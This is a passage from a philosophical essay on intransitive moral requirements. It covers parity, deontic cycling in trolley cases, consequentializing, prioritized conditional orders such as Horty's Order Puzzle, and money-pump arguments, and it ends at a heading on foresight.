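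Another explanation uses *parity* instead of prerogatives. Two options are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Parfit used a similar idea to explain why people may refuse to make great sacrifices. Parity is not transitive, so the bench could be on a par with the rescue, and the rescue on a par with lunch, even though lunch is better than the bench. Parity also fits the case with four options if lunch is better than the bench, saving both children is better than saving one, and every other pair is on a par.

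Parity explains better than exact equality why a sacrifice can be optional. As Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz point out, if a sacrifice were optional only because the reasons for and against it balanced exactly, making it slightly smaller would turn it into a duty. Parity is rough enough to persist through small changes like this.

But if saving the stranger is on a par with sitting on the bench, then it is not better, and most people believe that heroism is better. Tucker makes a similar objection about the car. Giving the money to charity is better than buying the car, yet people are permitted to buy the car, so neither equality nor parity can explain the permission. Prerogatives can, because they can permit an act even when the alternative is better.

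### When keeping the promise is costly too

Kamm has since replied that the difference in harm cannot explain her case. Keeping a promise can be a duty even when it harms you more than doing nothing would. A bodyguard, for example, may have to accept a serious injury to protect a client, although a passer-by would not have to accept the same injury to save a stranger. With the numbers above, however, a prerogative of 10 to avoid the injury would outweigh a reason of 3 to do the job, so the bodyguard would be allowed not to do it.

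The same harm must therefore count for less against the bodyguard's duty than against an optional rescue. Muñoz already says something like this about Roy. The difference between buying the car and respecting Roy's rights is the price of a car, just as it was between buying the car and helping strangers in Gus's case. But a person's prerogative to pursue her own interests has little or no force when pursuing them would violate someone's rights.

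Muñoz takes this idea from Hurka and Shubert, who argue for it with another example. If it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two others, it is equally wrong when you are one of the two. Your own interests must therefore count for more against the duty to do good than against the duty not to harm. Muñoz also mentions a rights-based view, on which the right to spend your own money does not include a right to take anyone else's. If a promise gives the other person a right that you keep it, either explanation could cover the bodyguard as well as Roy, and also Kamm's original case, where the difference in harm only makes the verdict easier to see.

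Kamm's other objection concerns two acts that would harm you equally. Suppose you would lose a leg either by doing your duty or by saving a stranger's life, and the rescue would do more good. Muñoz holds that when two options are equally harmful to you, you have no harm-based prerogative to choose either over the other. You would then have to save the stranger, because you have more reason to do so. Kamm thinks that you may do your duty instead. On her view, whether you may refuse to suffer a harm depends on what you would suffer it for as well as how great it is, and you may refuse so great a harm for something that isn't your duty.

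Muñoz could accept this by letting prerogatives depend on the purpose of a sacrifice. This would not affect Horton's case, because neither rescue there is a duty, so the difference Kamm describes gives you no excuse for saving only one child. Requirements would still not form a strict cycle, because only the prerogatives change. But the account would be less simple, since the strength of a prerogative would depend on the harms of both options, other people's rights, and the purpose of each sacrifice.

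Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz suggest a possible source for these differences by deriving prerogatives from rights that people hold against themselves and can waive. The fact that your kidney is yours helps to justify keeping it but does not count against donating it. You might waive your right to a leg for the sake of your duty and still refuse to waive it for a stranger, which would fit Kamm's verdict. However, people could not be free to waive such rights as selectively as they like. If you could waive your right to your arms to save one child but not to save both, you would again be free to let the second child die needlessly.

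## Whether commonsense morality as a whole is cyclic

Kamm's lunch promise makes permissions intransitive, but on Muñoz's account the reasons behind them can still be ranked, with most reason to save the stranger, less to go to lunch and least to sit on the bench. In *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality* (2012), Tim Willenken makes the bolder claim that someone's reasons can favour B over A and C over B, yet favour A over C. He calls this *deontic cycling* and argues that just about anything recognisable as commonsense morality leads to it.

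A version of the trolley problem illustrates how ordinary principles could have this result. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can do one of three things:

- A: leave the trolley alone, so that the five die.
- B: turn it onto a side track, where it will kill a man who is standing there.
- C: push the same man in front of it. His body will stop the trolley, and he will survive but lose both legs.

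| Pair | Stronger reason for | Principle that decides |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | Save more lives, if the death you cause is only a side effect |
| B or C | C | If the same man suffers and the same people live either way, harm him less |
| C or A | A | Do not use a person's body as a means of saving others |

(A reader who thinks that five lives justify the loss of two legs can make the man's injury worse, as long as he survives.)

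The principle against using people has a limited scope, like the spouses' agreement in the emergency room. It protects the man from the push when he would otherwise be safe. When he would otherwise be killed, the push is better for him, and there is no reason for a principle meant to protect him to forbid it. If the principle applied to every pair and outranked the others, the order would be B, A, C.

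One such case does not show that all of commonsense morality is cyclic, but each principle here would be hard to give up. Without the ban on using people, the bystander would be allowed to maim or kill anyone whose body would save enough others. Preferring B to C would mean killing a man to avoid injuring him. The easiest verdict to reject is probably B over A, since some people think it wrong to turn the trolley at all and so rank the options A, C, B.

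Having stronger reason to do something is also different from being required to do it. Many people think the bystander may turn the trolley but does not have to. On that view, the reasons still form a cycle, but the requirements are only weakly intransitive, because the bystander may choose either A or B.

Non-dominance then permits only A when all three options are open. Kamm has instead argued, under the name of *secondary permissibility*, that the bystander may push the man because she could otherwise permissibly have killed him, and the push is better for him. This violates contraction consistency, since the push becomes wrong again if the side track is closed. But the side track's effect on what the man stands to lose explains the violation.

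### What the argument assumes about different option sets

Willenken's circle combines comparisons from three option sets, so A, B and C must each be the same option wherever they appear. It might also seem that, if B is better than A and C is better than B, A can be better than C only if the value of one of the options depends on the alternative.

Larry Temkin holds that transitivity fails only if values depend on comparisons in this way. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, argues that it can fail even if they never change. Transitivity follows from three claims together:

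- One option is better than another if and only if its value is higher.
- An option's value stays the same whatever it is compared with.
- Values can be ranked like numbers on a line.

The first two are not enough without the third. Suppose we judge three philosophers by depth, elegance and funniness, and call one better than another if he or she scores higher on most of these:

| Philosopher | Depth | Elegance | Funniness |
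|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ellie | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Fumi | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Dina beats Ellie on depth and funniness, Ellie beats Fumi on depth and elegance, and Fumi beats Dina on elegance and funniness. No score changes from one comparison to the next. Muñoz does not recommend this rule, which ignores how large the differences are. Adding the scores would rank Dina first, Ellie second and Fumi third. The example only shows that fixed values can produce a cycle if they have several dimensions and we combine them in some way other than addition.

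The trolley case can be understood in the same way. Each act has the same effects on the man and the five in every comparison, but a different principle decides each pair. Willenken's argument therefore does not have to assume that an act's value shifts with its alternatives, though it must reject the natural idea that each act has a single overall strength of reason behind it. Willenken accepts that this is a real drawback, and concludes that we must choose between commonsense morality and some deeply plausible views about rational choice.

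### Two replies to Willenken

The choice is unnecessary if the circles are not genuine. *Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* (2012), a reply in the journal *Ethics*, argues that they appear only because of an idiosyncratic way of individuating actions, that is, deciding what counts as one action and what counts as two. It claims that the intransitivity disappears under traditional methods.

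In the trolley case, the doubtful item would be the push. By pushing, the bystander maims a man who was in no danger if the alternative is to leave the trolley alone, but maims him instead of killing him if the alternative is to turn it. If these are two different actions, "C" refers to both, and the three comparisons no longer form a cycle.

Simkulet (2014), in *The Deontic Cycling Problem*, argues that apparent cycles in commonsense morality result from incomplete descriptions of the cases. The description of the trolley case is certainly incomplete, because it doesn't explain how the bystander could be limited to B and C when a bystander normally has the option of doing nothing. Perhaps someone else has already turned the trolley towards the man. But then, if she failed to push him, she would be letting him die rather than killing him, and letting him die is not the option that we compared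 with A.

We can complete the story without this change. Suppose the bystander has stumbled and is about to fall on one of two levers. One lever turns the trolley, and the other works a machine that pushes the man in front of the trolley. She can control only which lever she hits. B and C are now her only options, and either would be her own doing. It still seems clear that she should choose C. The story is contrived, but it suggests that filling in details will not remove every cycle.

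Katz and Sandroni address a similar doubt about their climber, who may break into a cabin when stranded at the summit but not before setting out. One could object that breaking into a cabin at the top is a different act from breaking into one at the bottom. They reply that the case could be changed so that the only cabin is at the foot of the mountain, and the stranded climber phones a friend, who breaks in and brings up the equipment.

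### Splitting options, and Broome's limit

Adding details about levers and cabins cannot answer someone who counts the alternative itself as part of the option. On this view, the trolley case contains six options instead of three:

- A when B was available, and B when A was available
- B when C was available, and C when B was available
- C when A was available, and A when C was available

No option appears in more than one pair, so nothing connects the three comparisons and we cannot state a cycle. But the same reasoning would rule out every cycle. Someone who chose tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea for no reason would also count as consistent.

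John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice can escape the charge of inconsistency by treating staying at home after turning down the mountains as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Under Broome's requirement, he may do so only if avoiding cowardice, or some other difference between the two, justifies preferring one to the other.

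The trolley case seems to meet this requirement. It matters morally whether the push leaves the man worse off than he would otherwise have been, so we have grounds for treating C as two options. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the case contains a genuine cycle. We have no such grounds in the flood case. The rescuer's middle plan carries the same risk and saves the same two people whether the alternative is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous, and it is hard to see why anyone should care which alternative she had.

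Broome's requirement does not settle disputes by itself, because we first have to know which differences justify a preference. Someone who thinks that a person's death or injury matters in the same way whatever the alternative was will not split the push into two options, and will still find a cycle. Splitting the push also risks arguing in a circle. If we distinguish the options as "pushing the man permissibly" and "pushing him wrongly", we cannot then use that difference to explain why one is permissible and the other is wrong.

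### Katz and Sandroni's answer

Katz and Sandroni consider such a split in their self-defence case, where a person may use deadly force to save himself from serious injury but not to save his manuscript. One could divide deadly force into two options, using it legally and using it illegally. They give three replies:

- *The method proves too much.* It would remove every intransitivity, and we should not want to deny that there are any.
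- *It leaves gaps in the ranking.* As with the patients in the emergency room, some of the new options can never be on offer together, such as using force legally and losing the manuscript.
- *It makes no practical difference.* People can still reach a forbidden result by an indirect route, as the manuscript writer does with the loan shark, whatever names we give to the options.

Broome's requirement answers the complaint that the method proves too much, since it allows some splits and forbids others. The complaint about gaps is harder to assess. People can have preferences between things they could never choose between, such as living in ancient Athens or ancient Rome. Maurice may likewise like the cowardly way of staying at home less than the other way, although he can never choose between them. But we cannot infer from such preferences what anyone should do, so we have little to guide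 us in filling the gaps.

Not every condition attached to an option causes this problem. Katz and Sandroni point out that "taking an umbrella if it rains" is harmless, because the weather does not depend on what else the person could do. In their cases, an option's legality does depend on the person's other options.

Their practical reply shows that splitting options does not make the law harder to exploit. The law's verdicts may still be consistent, because a sensible law can treat a person differently after circumstances change. Whether the indirect route is objectionable depends on the case.

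### Representing a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes

Willenken's main target is a project called *consequentializing*. Act-consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Utilitarians rank outcomes by happiness, but a consequentializer can choose a different ranking to fit almost any moral view. If it is wrong to break promises, for instance, the consequentializer can count a broken promise as a bad part of the outcome.

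The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a harder case, in which commonsense morality forbids Abe to break his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are worse than one, so an impartial ranking wrongly favors Abe breaking his. Consequentializers therefore usually give each agent a separate ranking, and Abe's puts his own broken promise below two broken by other people.

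Giving each agent a separate ranking does not help with deontic cycling, because the whole cycle arises for a single agent. If the bystander's reasons favour B over A, C over B and A over C, any ranking of outcomes that matches them must be cyclic too. This is why Willenken thinks agent-centred rankings cannot reconcile consequentialism with commonsense morality. *Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* suggests they may be able to if the cycles disappear.

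Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, works out exactly which theories a ranking can represent. He defines a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds on which the right acts are always those with the highest-ranked outcomes. A theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality.* Any two agents with the same alternatives have the same permissions.
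- *No moral dilemmas.* At least one act is right in every finite option set.
- *Dominance.* If x is right and y is wrong in one option set, then y is never right when x is available.

A strict cycle violates the ban on dilemmas if non-dominance holds. An argument from Brown's proof shows that weak intransitivity also causes problems. Weak intransitivity occurs, for example, when x is permitted if the alternative is y, and y is permitted if the alternative is z, but z is required over x.

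1. With only x and z available, z is right and x is wrong. By dominance, x is wrong whenever z is available, including when all three are.
2. If y were right in the full set, dominance would make x wrong whenever y was available. But x is permitted when y is the only alternative. So y is wrong in the full set.
3. If z were right in the full set, dominance would make y wrong whenever z was available. But y is permitted when z is the only alternative. So z is wrong as well.

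A theory with weak intransitivity must therefore either accept a dilemma or violate dominance. The law of duress violates dominance, for the same reason it violates Sen's property beta. Kamm's verdict on the trolley also violates dominance, since the push is wrong when the only alternative is to leave the trolley alone, but right when the bystander could also turn it. Commonsense morality can thus avoid every dilemma and still resist consequentializing.

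One could try to restore the ranking by letting an outcome's value depend on the option set, which is another way of splitting options. Brown objects that this would allow too many suitable rankings. Only comparisons within an option set affect what is right, so one could change the comparisons between outcomes from different sets at will, and no single ranking would deserve to be called "the good". Katz and Sandroni find the same gaps in comparisons between sets when they split legal options.

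Any theory without dilemmas has at least one suitable ranking, since we can put the permitted acts tied at the top of each option set and the forbidden acts below them. A consequentializer might be content with this, but finding such a ranking would show only that the theory always permits something.

### Dilemmas and cyclic rankings

Brown's second condition excludes any theory with prohibition dilemmas. An example would be a theory that absolutely forbids violating anyone's rights, even when a person cannot avoid violating somebody's. Brown is happy for consequentialism to exclude such theories, partly because he finds dilemmas implausible and partly because excluding them shows that consequentialism is not an empty doctrine.

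Peterson (2008) replies in *The Asymmetry Argument* that a ranking can represent dilemmas if it is allowed to be cyclic. If A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, each act has an alternative with a better outcome, so all three are wrong. Brown defines rankings as transitive, which excludes Peterson's proposal but does not refute it.

A cyclic ranking suits the trolley case, where each option beats another, but not a simple conflict between two equally serious promises. In *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, Suikkanen discusses David, who has promised to phone both his wife and a friend at exactly five o'clock. He can phone his wife, phone his friend or phone neither. Suppose all three are wrong. Phoning neither breaks both promises, so it presumably outranks nothing. A ranking could then forbid both calls only if phoning his wife outranked phoning his friend and phoning his friend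 outranked phoning his wife, which makes no sense.

Peterson also argues that consequentializers need numbers that measure how much better one act is than another, not just an order. A ranking based on such numbers cannot be cyclic.

Peterson's other suggestion, an incomplete ranking, would cover David's case. If neither call is better and they are not equally good, neither is at least as good as every alternative. One could then judge both wrong, but only on the stricter of the two ways of moving from pairs to larger sets. Brown argues for the more lenient way with the example of a guide who promises to show a visitor one of Britain's most impressive sights. If the guide chooses Salisbury Cathedral, and Stonehenge is not more impressive, less impressive or equally impressive, the visitor has no complaint. An option that nothing surpasses is one of the best, so consequentialism must permit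 it.

James Dreier, who holds that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent, rejects incomplete rankings as a source of dilemmas for a similar reason. According to Suikkanen, Dreier cannot see why two acts would both be wrong merely because neither is better than the other, and thinks such a theory would no longer guide action. This objection only partly applies to a cyclic ranking. Each act is then wrong because a better one is available, but the ranking guides action no better, since whatever the agent does is still wrong.

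According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier concedes that consequentialism cannot accommodate prohibition dilemmas and dismisses theories that contain them as implausible. This protects his thesis from an absolute doctrine of rights. The same defence would be much less attractive against Willenken, because if nearly every form of commonsense morality is cyclic and the cycles lead to dilemmas, Dreier would have to dismiss nearly every form as implausible.

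How much this matters depends on the purpose of consequentializing. Dreier wants to show that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant, so a single plausible theory without a consequentialist equivalent would be a counterexample. Seth Lazar wants to apply decision theory to duties when the facts are uncertain. A cyclic ranking would be useless for this, because it supplies no values to weight by their probabilities. Others want only a moral theory that is more convincing than both utilitarianism and its usual rivals. They can adjust their moral judgements and their ranking together, so if the trolley verdicts do form a circle, they can give up one of them.

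## Orders from three officers: ranked rules that trigger one another

All the cycles so far come from comparing verdicts on different pairs of options. Ranked rules can also cause trouble within a single situation, if obeying one rule brings another into force. The best-known example is the *Order Puzzle*, which the philosopher John Horty put in military terms. Corporal O'Reilly has standing orders from three superiors, here from weakest to strongest:

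1. The Captain, who dislikes the cold, orders him to turn the heat on in winter.
2. The Major, who wants to save energy, orders him to keep the window shut in winter.
3. The Colonel, who dislikes being too warm, orders him to open the window whenever the heat is on.

It is winter, and if O'Reilly obeys the Captain, the Colonel's order takes effect and conflicts with the Major's. He cannot obey all three. The officers' ranking is clear, but logicians disagree about what he should do.

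### Three procedures and three answers

*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) compares three procedures for such cases. Each takes the facts and the ranked orders and returns a list of duties.

At each step, *Greedy* takes the orders whose conditions hold, given the facts and the duties already accepted, and accepts the strongest one that contradicts nothing so far. At first only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply, so Greedy accepts the Major's and then the Captain's. The duty to turn the heat on triggers the Colonel's order, but that order contradicts the duty to keep the window shut, so Greedy skips it. O'Reilly must turn the heat on and keep the window shut.

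*Reduction* begins with a guess at the whole list of duties. It takes every order whose condition holds, given the facts and the guess, and treats it as unconditional. It then accepts these orders from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradicts an earlier one. The guess is an answer only if the procedure returns exactly the same list. Three guesses show how this works:

- *Heat on, window open.* All three orders apply. Reduction accepts the Colonel's, skips the Major's and accepts the Captain's, which returns the guess.
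- *Heat on, window shut.* All three orders apply again, so the result is again heat on and window open. The guess fails.
- *Window shut, nothing about the heat.* The Colonel's order does not apply, so the result is heat on and window shut. This guess fails too.

No other guess returns itself, so O'Reilly must turn the heat on and open the window.

*Optimization* chooses which orders to keep before it works out any duties. It goes from strongest to weakest, keeping each order that O'Reilly could obey together with those already kept. He can obey both the Colonel and the Major by leaving the heat off. Adding the Captain's order would require the window to be open and shut at once, so Optimization drops it. The two remaining orders produce only one duty, to keep the window shut.

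### Ranking the four outcomes

O'Reilly can bring about four combinations of heat and window. We can rank them by the strongest order that each one breaks:

| Outcome | Orders broken | Strongest order broken | Procedure that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat off, window shut | Captain's | Captain's | Optimization |
| Heat on, window open | Major's | Major's | Reduction |
| Heat off, window open | Major's and Captain's | Major's | none |
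| Heat on, window shut | Colonel's | Colonel's | Greedy |

The two middle outcomes tie on this measure, though the first of them is better if we go on to count weaker orders. Either way the ranking is transitive. Each order simply divides the four outcomes into those that break it and those that don't, so each order ranks them completely and transitively, and a lexical combination of such rankings cannot cycle. (An order whose condition does not hold counts as unbroken, which is one of several ways to keep a ranking transitive when rules are silent.)

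So the puzzle contains no cycle of requirements. If O'Reilly lost one of his options, say because the heater broke, the remaining outcomes would keep the same ranking. The fault lies in the Greedy procedure, which picks the lowest-ranked of the four outcomes, the only one that breaks the Colonel's order. It does so because it commits O'Reilly to a shut window before the Colonel's order applies and never revises that choice.

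Optimization leads to the top outcome only if O'Reilly leaves the heat off, but its list of duties doesn't include this. If he turned the heat on for his own comfort, the Colonel's order would apply and defeat the Major's, and he would have to open the window. Liao and colleagues consider only the orders that the officers actually gave, so they don't fill this gap by reading the Colonel's order backwards and inferring from the duty to keep the window shut that the heat must stay off. Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, gives a good reason for caution about such inferences. A law that requires drivers to show their licence if the police stop them doesn't oblige a driver without a licence to avoid the police.

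### What each procedure has in its favour

Liao and colleagues prove that Greedy amounts to the *weakest link* principle, on which a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest rule. The case for opening the window depends on the Captain's order to turn the heat on, so it is no stronger than that order, and the Major's order defeats it. The principle suits reasoning from uncertain evidence, where each further step is another chance to go wrong. *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016) proves, for one refined version of the comparison, that a longer argument never ranks above a part of itself. But the principle supports only shutting the window. Turning the heat on as well breaks the Colonel's order, and the principle gives O'Reilly no reason to do that.

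In the Order Puzzle, Reduction corresponds to the *last link* principle, which ranks a chain of rules by its final rule. The chain leading to an open window ends with the Colonel's rule, and the Colonel outranks the Major. Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter first proposed this kind of test for default reasoning, in which people draw conclusions that further information may overturn. Reduction avoids some of Greedy's mistakes because it checks a finished list of duties against every order that the list brings into force.

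Horty defends Reduction's answer in a passage Hansen quotes. Suppose O'Reilly faces a court martial for any order he disobeys without an excuse, and the only excuse is that obeying it would have meant disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If he turns the heat on and opens the window, he has disobeyed only the Major, and he can plead that keeping the window shut would have meant disobeying the Colonel.

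Hansen accepts the principle but thinks Horty misapplies it. Before O'Reilly touches the heater, he can obey the Major without disobeying the Colonel. Their orders conflict only once he obeys the Captain, the most junior of the three. Obeying the Captain also means disobeying someone more senior: the Colonel if the window is shut, the Major if it is open. O'Reilly therefore has an excuse for disobeying the Captain from the start, but he gets an excuse for disobeying the Major only by obeying the Captain first.

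Hansen imagines a pacifist who believes that he must not fight a certain man, but also that he must defend himself if the man attacks, and that the duty of self-defence ranks higher. A friend then asks him to provoke the man, who will certainly attack. On Horty's reasoning, the pacifist may agree, since the duty to defend himself will excuse the fight. Hansen thinks the pacifist would rightly feel guilty for having caused the fight.

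The details of the military story may influence our judgement. Heating a room with the window open wastes energy, which defeats the Major's purpose, and it won't keep the Captain very warm either. Another of Hansen's examples avoids this complication. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink. Your best friend, who ranks second, asks you to drive if you go to the party. An acquaintance, who ranks last, asks you to have a drink with them if you go. Suppose you go. Under Greedy, you should drink and drive. Under Reduction, you should drink and not drive. Under Optimization, you should drive, and since your mother's order still stands, you should not drink. Hansen thinks Optimization is clearly right here, and it is hard to see why an acquaintance's request should release you from your best friend's.

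Reduction allows that kind of release. Under Reduction, O'Reilly must keep the window shut if the Captain gives no order. Once the Captain adds his order, O'Reilly must open the window, so the weakest of the three orders has released him from a stronger one. Optimization never allows this, because it selects which stronger orders to keep before it considers a weaker one.

### Overriding an order or making an exception to it

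Reduction looks better if the Colonel's order creates an exception to the Major's. Suppose the Major meant "keep the window shut unless the heat is on". Turning the heat on and opening the window would then break no order, so this outcome would move to the top of the ranking.

Hansen considers reasoning of this kind in a factory. On a sign, the director orders workers to press a red button if a light flashes. The foreman tells a new trainee never to press the button, and a colleague suggests making the light flash for fun. The trainee reasons that the foreman can't have meant to contradict the director, so he must have meant "don't press it unless the light flashes". He makes the light flash, presses the button and thinks he has pleased everybody. Hansen expects him to lose his job. Judges do reinterpret laws to make them consistent, as Hansen acknowledges, but a ranking is there to resolve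 the conflicts that remain when orders come from different people who did not coordinate them.

If O'Reilly finds the heat already on, it makes little difference whether the Major's order has been overridden or never applied, since he should open the window either way. Knoks, in *Moral Principles*, finds a close formal connection between the two ideas. One of his models gives moral principles weights, and another gives them built-in "unless" clauses. The first is equivalent to part of the second. But in the weighted model, only the facts can bring a principle into play, never the demands of another principle. The difference between being overridden and not applying matters when an agent can choose whether to bring about the exception, as O'Reilly can. He has a reason to avoid the conflict if the Major's order has merely lost to a stronger one, but not if it has an exception.

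An officer can also cancel an order explicitly. In another military example, from Horty's *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, the Captain orders a soldier to do something, the Major orders him not to, and the Colonel orders him to ignore the Major. The soldier should then do what the Captain says, even though the Colonel has expressed no view about the act itself. Reduction's answer would be easy to defend if O'Reilly's Colonel had told him to ignore the Major's order whenever the heat was on, but that Colonel only ordered the window open.

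### An alarm, a fan and no stable answer

The Order Puzzle has one answer under Reduction, but other sets of rules have none. Suppose a storeroom has these three rules, from weakest to strongest:

1. If the alarm sounds, enter the room.
2. If you enter the room, run the fan.
3. If the fan runs, do not enter the room.

The third is a safety rule. All three rules apply to the same period, and "entering" includes being in the room at any point during it, so an attendant can't comply by going in first and then switching on the fan. The alarm sounds.

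Reduction tests its guesses as follows:

| Guess | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 1 and 2 | Enter, run the fan |
| Enter, run the fan | 1, 2 and 3 | Run the fan, do not enter |
| Run the fan, do not enter | 1 and 3 | Do not enter |
| Do not enter | 1 | Enter |

Each guess leads to the next, and the fourth leads back to the first. In the second row, for example, the safety rule comes first and rules out entering, the fan rule adds the fan, and the alarm rule then contradicts the safety rule. In the third row, the guess is that the attendant stays out, so the fan rule no longer applies and nothing requires the fan. Every other guess also fails. An empty list leads to "enter", and "run the fan" on its own leads to "do not enter". Reduction therefore has no answer.

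At first only the alarm rule applies, so Greedy accepts it, and then the fan rule. The safety rule comes into force too late, and the attendant enters with the fan running. Optimization keeps the safety rule and the fan rule, since she can obey both by staying out. Adding the alarm rule would require her both to enter and not to enter, so Optimization drops it, and she has no duty to enter.

As in the Order Puzzle, the outcomes do not form a cycle. Staying out breaks only the alarm rule, entering without the fan breaks the fan rule, and entering with the fan breaks the safety rule. Reduction cycles because it depends on which rules apply, and that changes with the guess. Someone might still object to leaving the alarm unanswered, particularly if a person could be trapped inside. That would be a reason to rank the alarm rule higher or to let people enter without the fan.

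### Responses to rules that undermine themselves

Horty reduces the problem to two rules. The weaker is "do A", and the stronger is "if you are to do A, don't do A". If we accept only the first, the second applies and defeats it. If we accept neither, nothing stands in the way of the first. The second can't stand alone, because its condition then fails, and accepting both is contradictory. Horty lists three possible responses:

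- Ban sets of rules that contain such vicious circles.
- Revise the definition of an acceptable answer, using methods that logicians developed for theories of truth. (Those theories face a similar problem with the liar's sentence "this sentence is false", which is false if true and true if false.)
- Accept that some sets of rules have no answer.

A ban would exclude the alarm rules, but it would be hard to enforce if different people issue the rules without consulting one another. It also would not apply to the Order Puzzle, because no chain of orders in that puzzle leads from an act to its own prohibition.

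Horty considers the last response harmless if we cautiously accept only conclusions that belong to every acceptable answer. One of Hansen's examples suggests otherwise. A doctor tells you to wear a scarf if you go out, your friends ask you to go out without a scarf, and your aunt, who ranks last, asks you to write her a letter. Reduction's test again finds no answer, because the friends' request brings the doctor's order into force and the doctor's order then defeats the request. If your duties are whatever every answer includes, then everything is trivially a duty, including both writing to your aunt and not writing to her. If your duties are instead whatever at least one answer includes, you have none, so you don't have to write to your aunt, even though the letter has nothing to do with the conflict over the scarf. Optimization drops the friends' request and keeps the other two.

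Reduction can also have too many answers. An abstract example from Liao and colleagues fits the following office rules, from weakest to strongest:

1. On Mondays, hold the meeting.
2. On Mondays, do not hold the meeting.
3. If you hold the meeting, serve lunch.
4. If you serve lunch, hold the meeting.

On a Monday, "do not hold the meeting" returns itself, because only the first two rules apply and the second is stronger. So does "hold the meeting and serve lunch", because lunch is a strong reason for the meeting, even though the meeting is the only reason for lunch. Greedy and Optimization both cancel the meeting. This seems right, since otherwise a weak rule would prevail merely because the two strongest rules support each other.

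### Rules whose conditions do not hold

One could prevent these loops by allowing only facts to bring rules into force, as Knoks does in the weighted model. When the alarm sounds, only the alarm rule applies, so the attendant should enter. But by the same method, O'Reilly should turn the heat on and keep the window shut, because the Colonel's order does not yet apply. Hansen calls a similar method naive for this reason. One can reply that the duties will change as soon as the heat is on, and that O'Reilly must then open the window. But by obeying the Captain, he would still end up disobeying the Major. In the storeroom, if the duties were updated in this way, the attendant would have to enter, switch on the fan and then leave. If she switched the fan off once she was outside, the alarm rule would require her to go back in.

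Optimization, by contrast, lets a rule count before its condition holds. Hansen justifies this by arguing that people can obey a conditional order without doing anything. Suppose a friend tells you to visit if you go to Luxembourg next month. You can stay at home all month without disobeying. It therefore makes sense to ask which orders an agent can obey together, including those that don't yet apply.

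Andersen and Rendsvig defend a related view about beliefs in *Believing in Default Rules*. Most systems of default reasoning ignore a rule until its condition is established. Suppose you and your aunt Petunia are the only guests invited to a wedding. You have a reason to go if she goes, because you enjoy her company, and a reason to go if she doesn't, because otherwise nobody will be there. You don't know what she will do, so neither rule applies, and the usual systems don't conclude that you should go. Andersen and Rendsvig treat each rule as a reason to believe the corresponding "if … then" statement, and the two statements together imply that you should go. Their system always has at least one consistent answer.

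The drawback is that such statements support more conclusions than the rules seem to. Someone who accepts that a match lights if struck must also believe, until they learn better, that it lights if struck when wet. Andersen and Rendsvig accept this as an ordinary risk of having beliefs to act on. With orders, the results can be odder. Suppose you must wear a raincoat if it rains and your best suit if it doesn't. If the suit is at the laundry, the two "if … then" statements imply that you must wear the raincoat, even in sunshine. Hansen avoids committing himself to this conclusion by using the statements only to decide which orders to keep. A separate step works out the duties and can be restricted to orders whose conditions hold. This is also why Optimization can drop the Captain's order without requiring O'Reilly to leave the heat off.

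Logicians and computer scientists are still building systems of both kinds. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, attach to proof steps a record of what must and must not follow for a norm to apply, so a reader can check each step locally. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) lets the user choose the priorities and looks for the most important norms that an agent can keep together, an aim close to Optimization's. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) records the order in which norms arise, which lawyers also use when they prefer a later law to an earlier one. It treats a norm as active when the situation entails its condition. An agent that plans with such norms has to look ahead, because a step that breaks no active norm, such as turning on a heater, can activate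 one that the rest of the plan will break.

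## What happens to an agent who obeys cyclic requirements

An agent who obeys a strict cycle one pair at a time can pay for a series of switches and end up where she started. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes used this argument, now called the *money pump*, against cyclic preferences in 1955. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) retells their example. Mr S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers the first post to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. His department head charges him $25 for each move to a post he prefers, and can keep doing so indefinitely.

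In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives a reason someone might have such preferences. They might choose the more prestigious job when the salaries are close, but the better-paid job when the salaries are far apart. The flood rescuer's choices follow the same pattern, with lives in place of prestige and safety in place of salary.

### The rescuer pays to go round

Suppose the rescuer's service has assigned her plan A, which is the riskiest of her three plans and saves the most people. The equipment depot will let her change plans, but it offers only one alternative at a time, and each change costs her $10 of her own money.

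| Offer | Why she must accept | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Swap A for C | C is two points safer | $10 |
| Swap C for B | B saves one more, and the risks are within the tolerance | $20 |
| Swap B for A | A saves one more, and the risks are within the tolerance | $30 |

She is back at plan A and $30 poorer. If her weakest rule is not to waste money, this result is worse by her own rules than plan A for nothing, because the two are equally safe and save the same number of people.

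The argument makes three assumptions:

- *The requirements hold at every step.* She compares the plan she has with the plan on offer, and it makes no difference that she has just paid to leave A.
- *The fee never outweighs a requirement.* For preferences, Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least some small amount for it. The rescuer's rules guarantee much more than this. Money counts only when safety and lives are level, so the depot could charge $10,000.
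- *She does not plan ahead.* She treats each offer as if it were the last.

### Foresight

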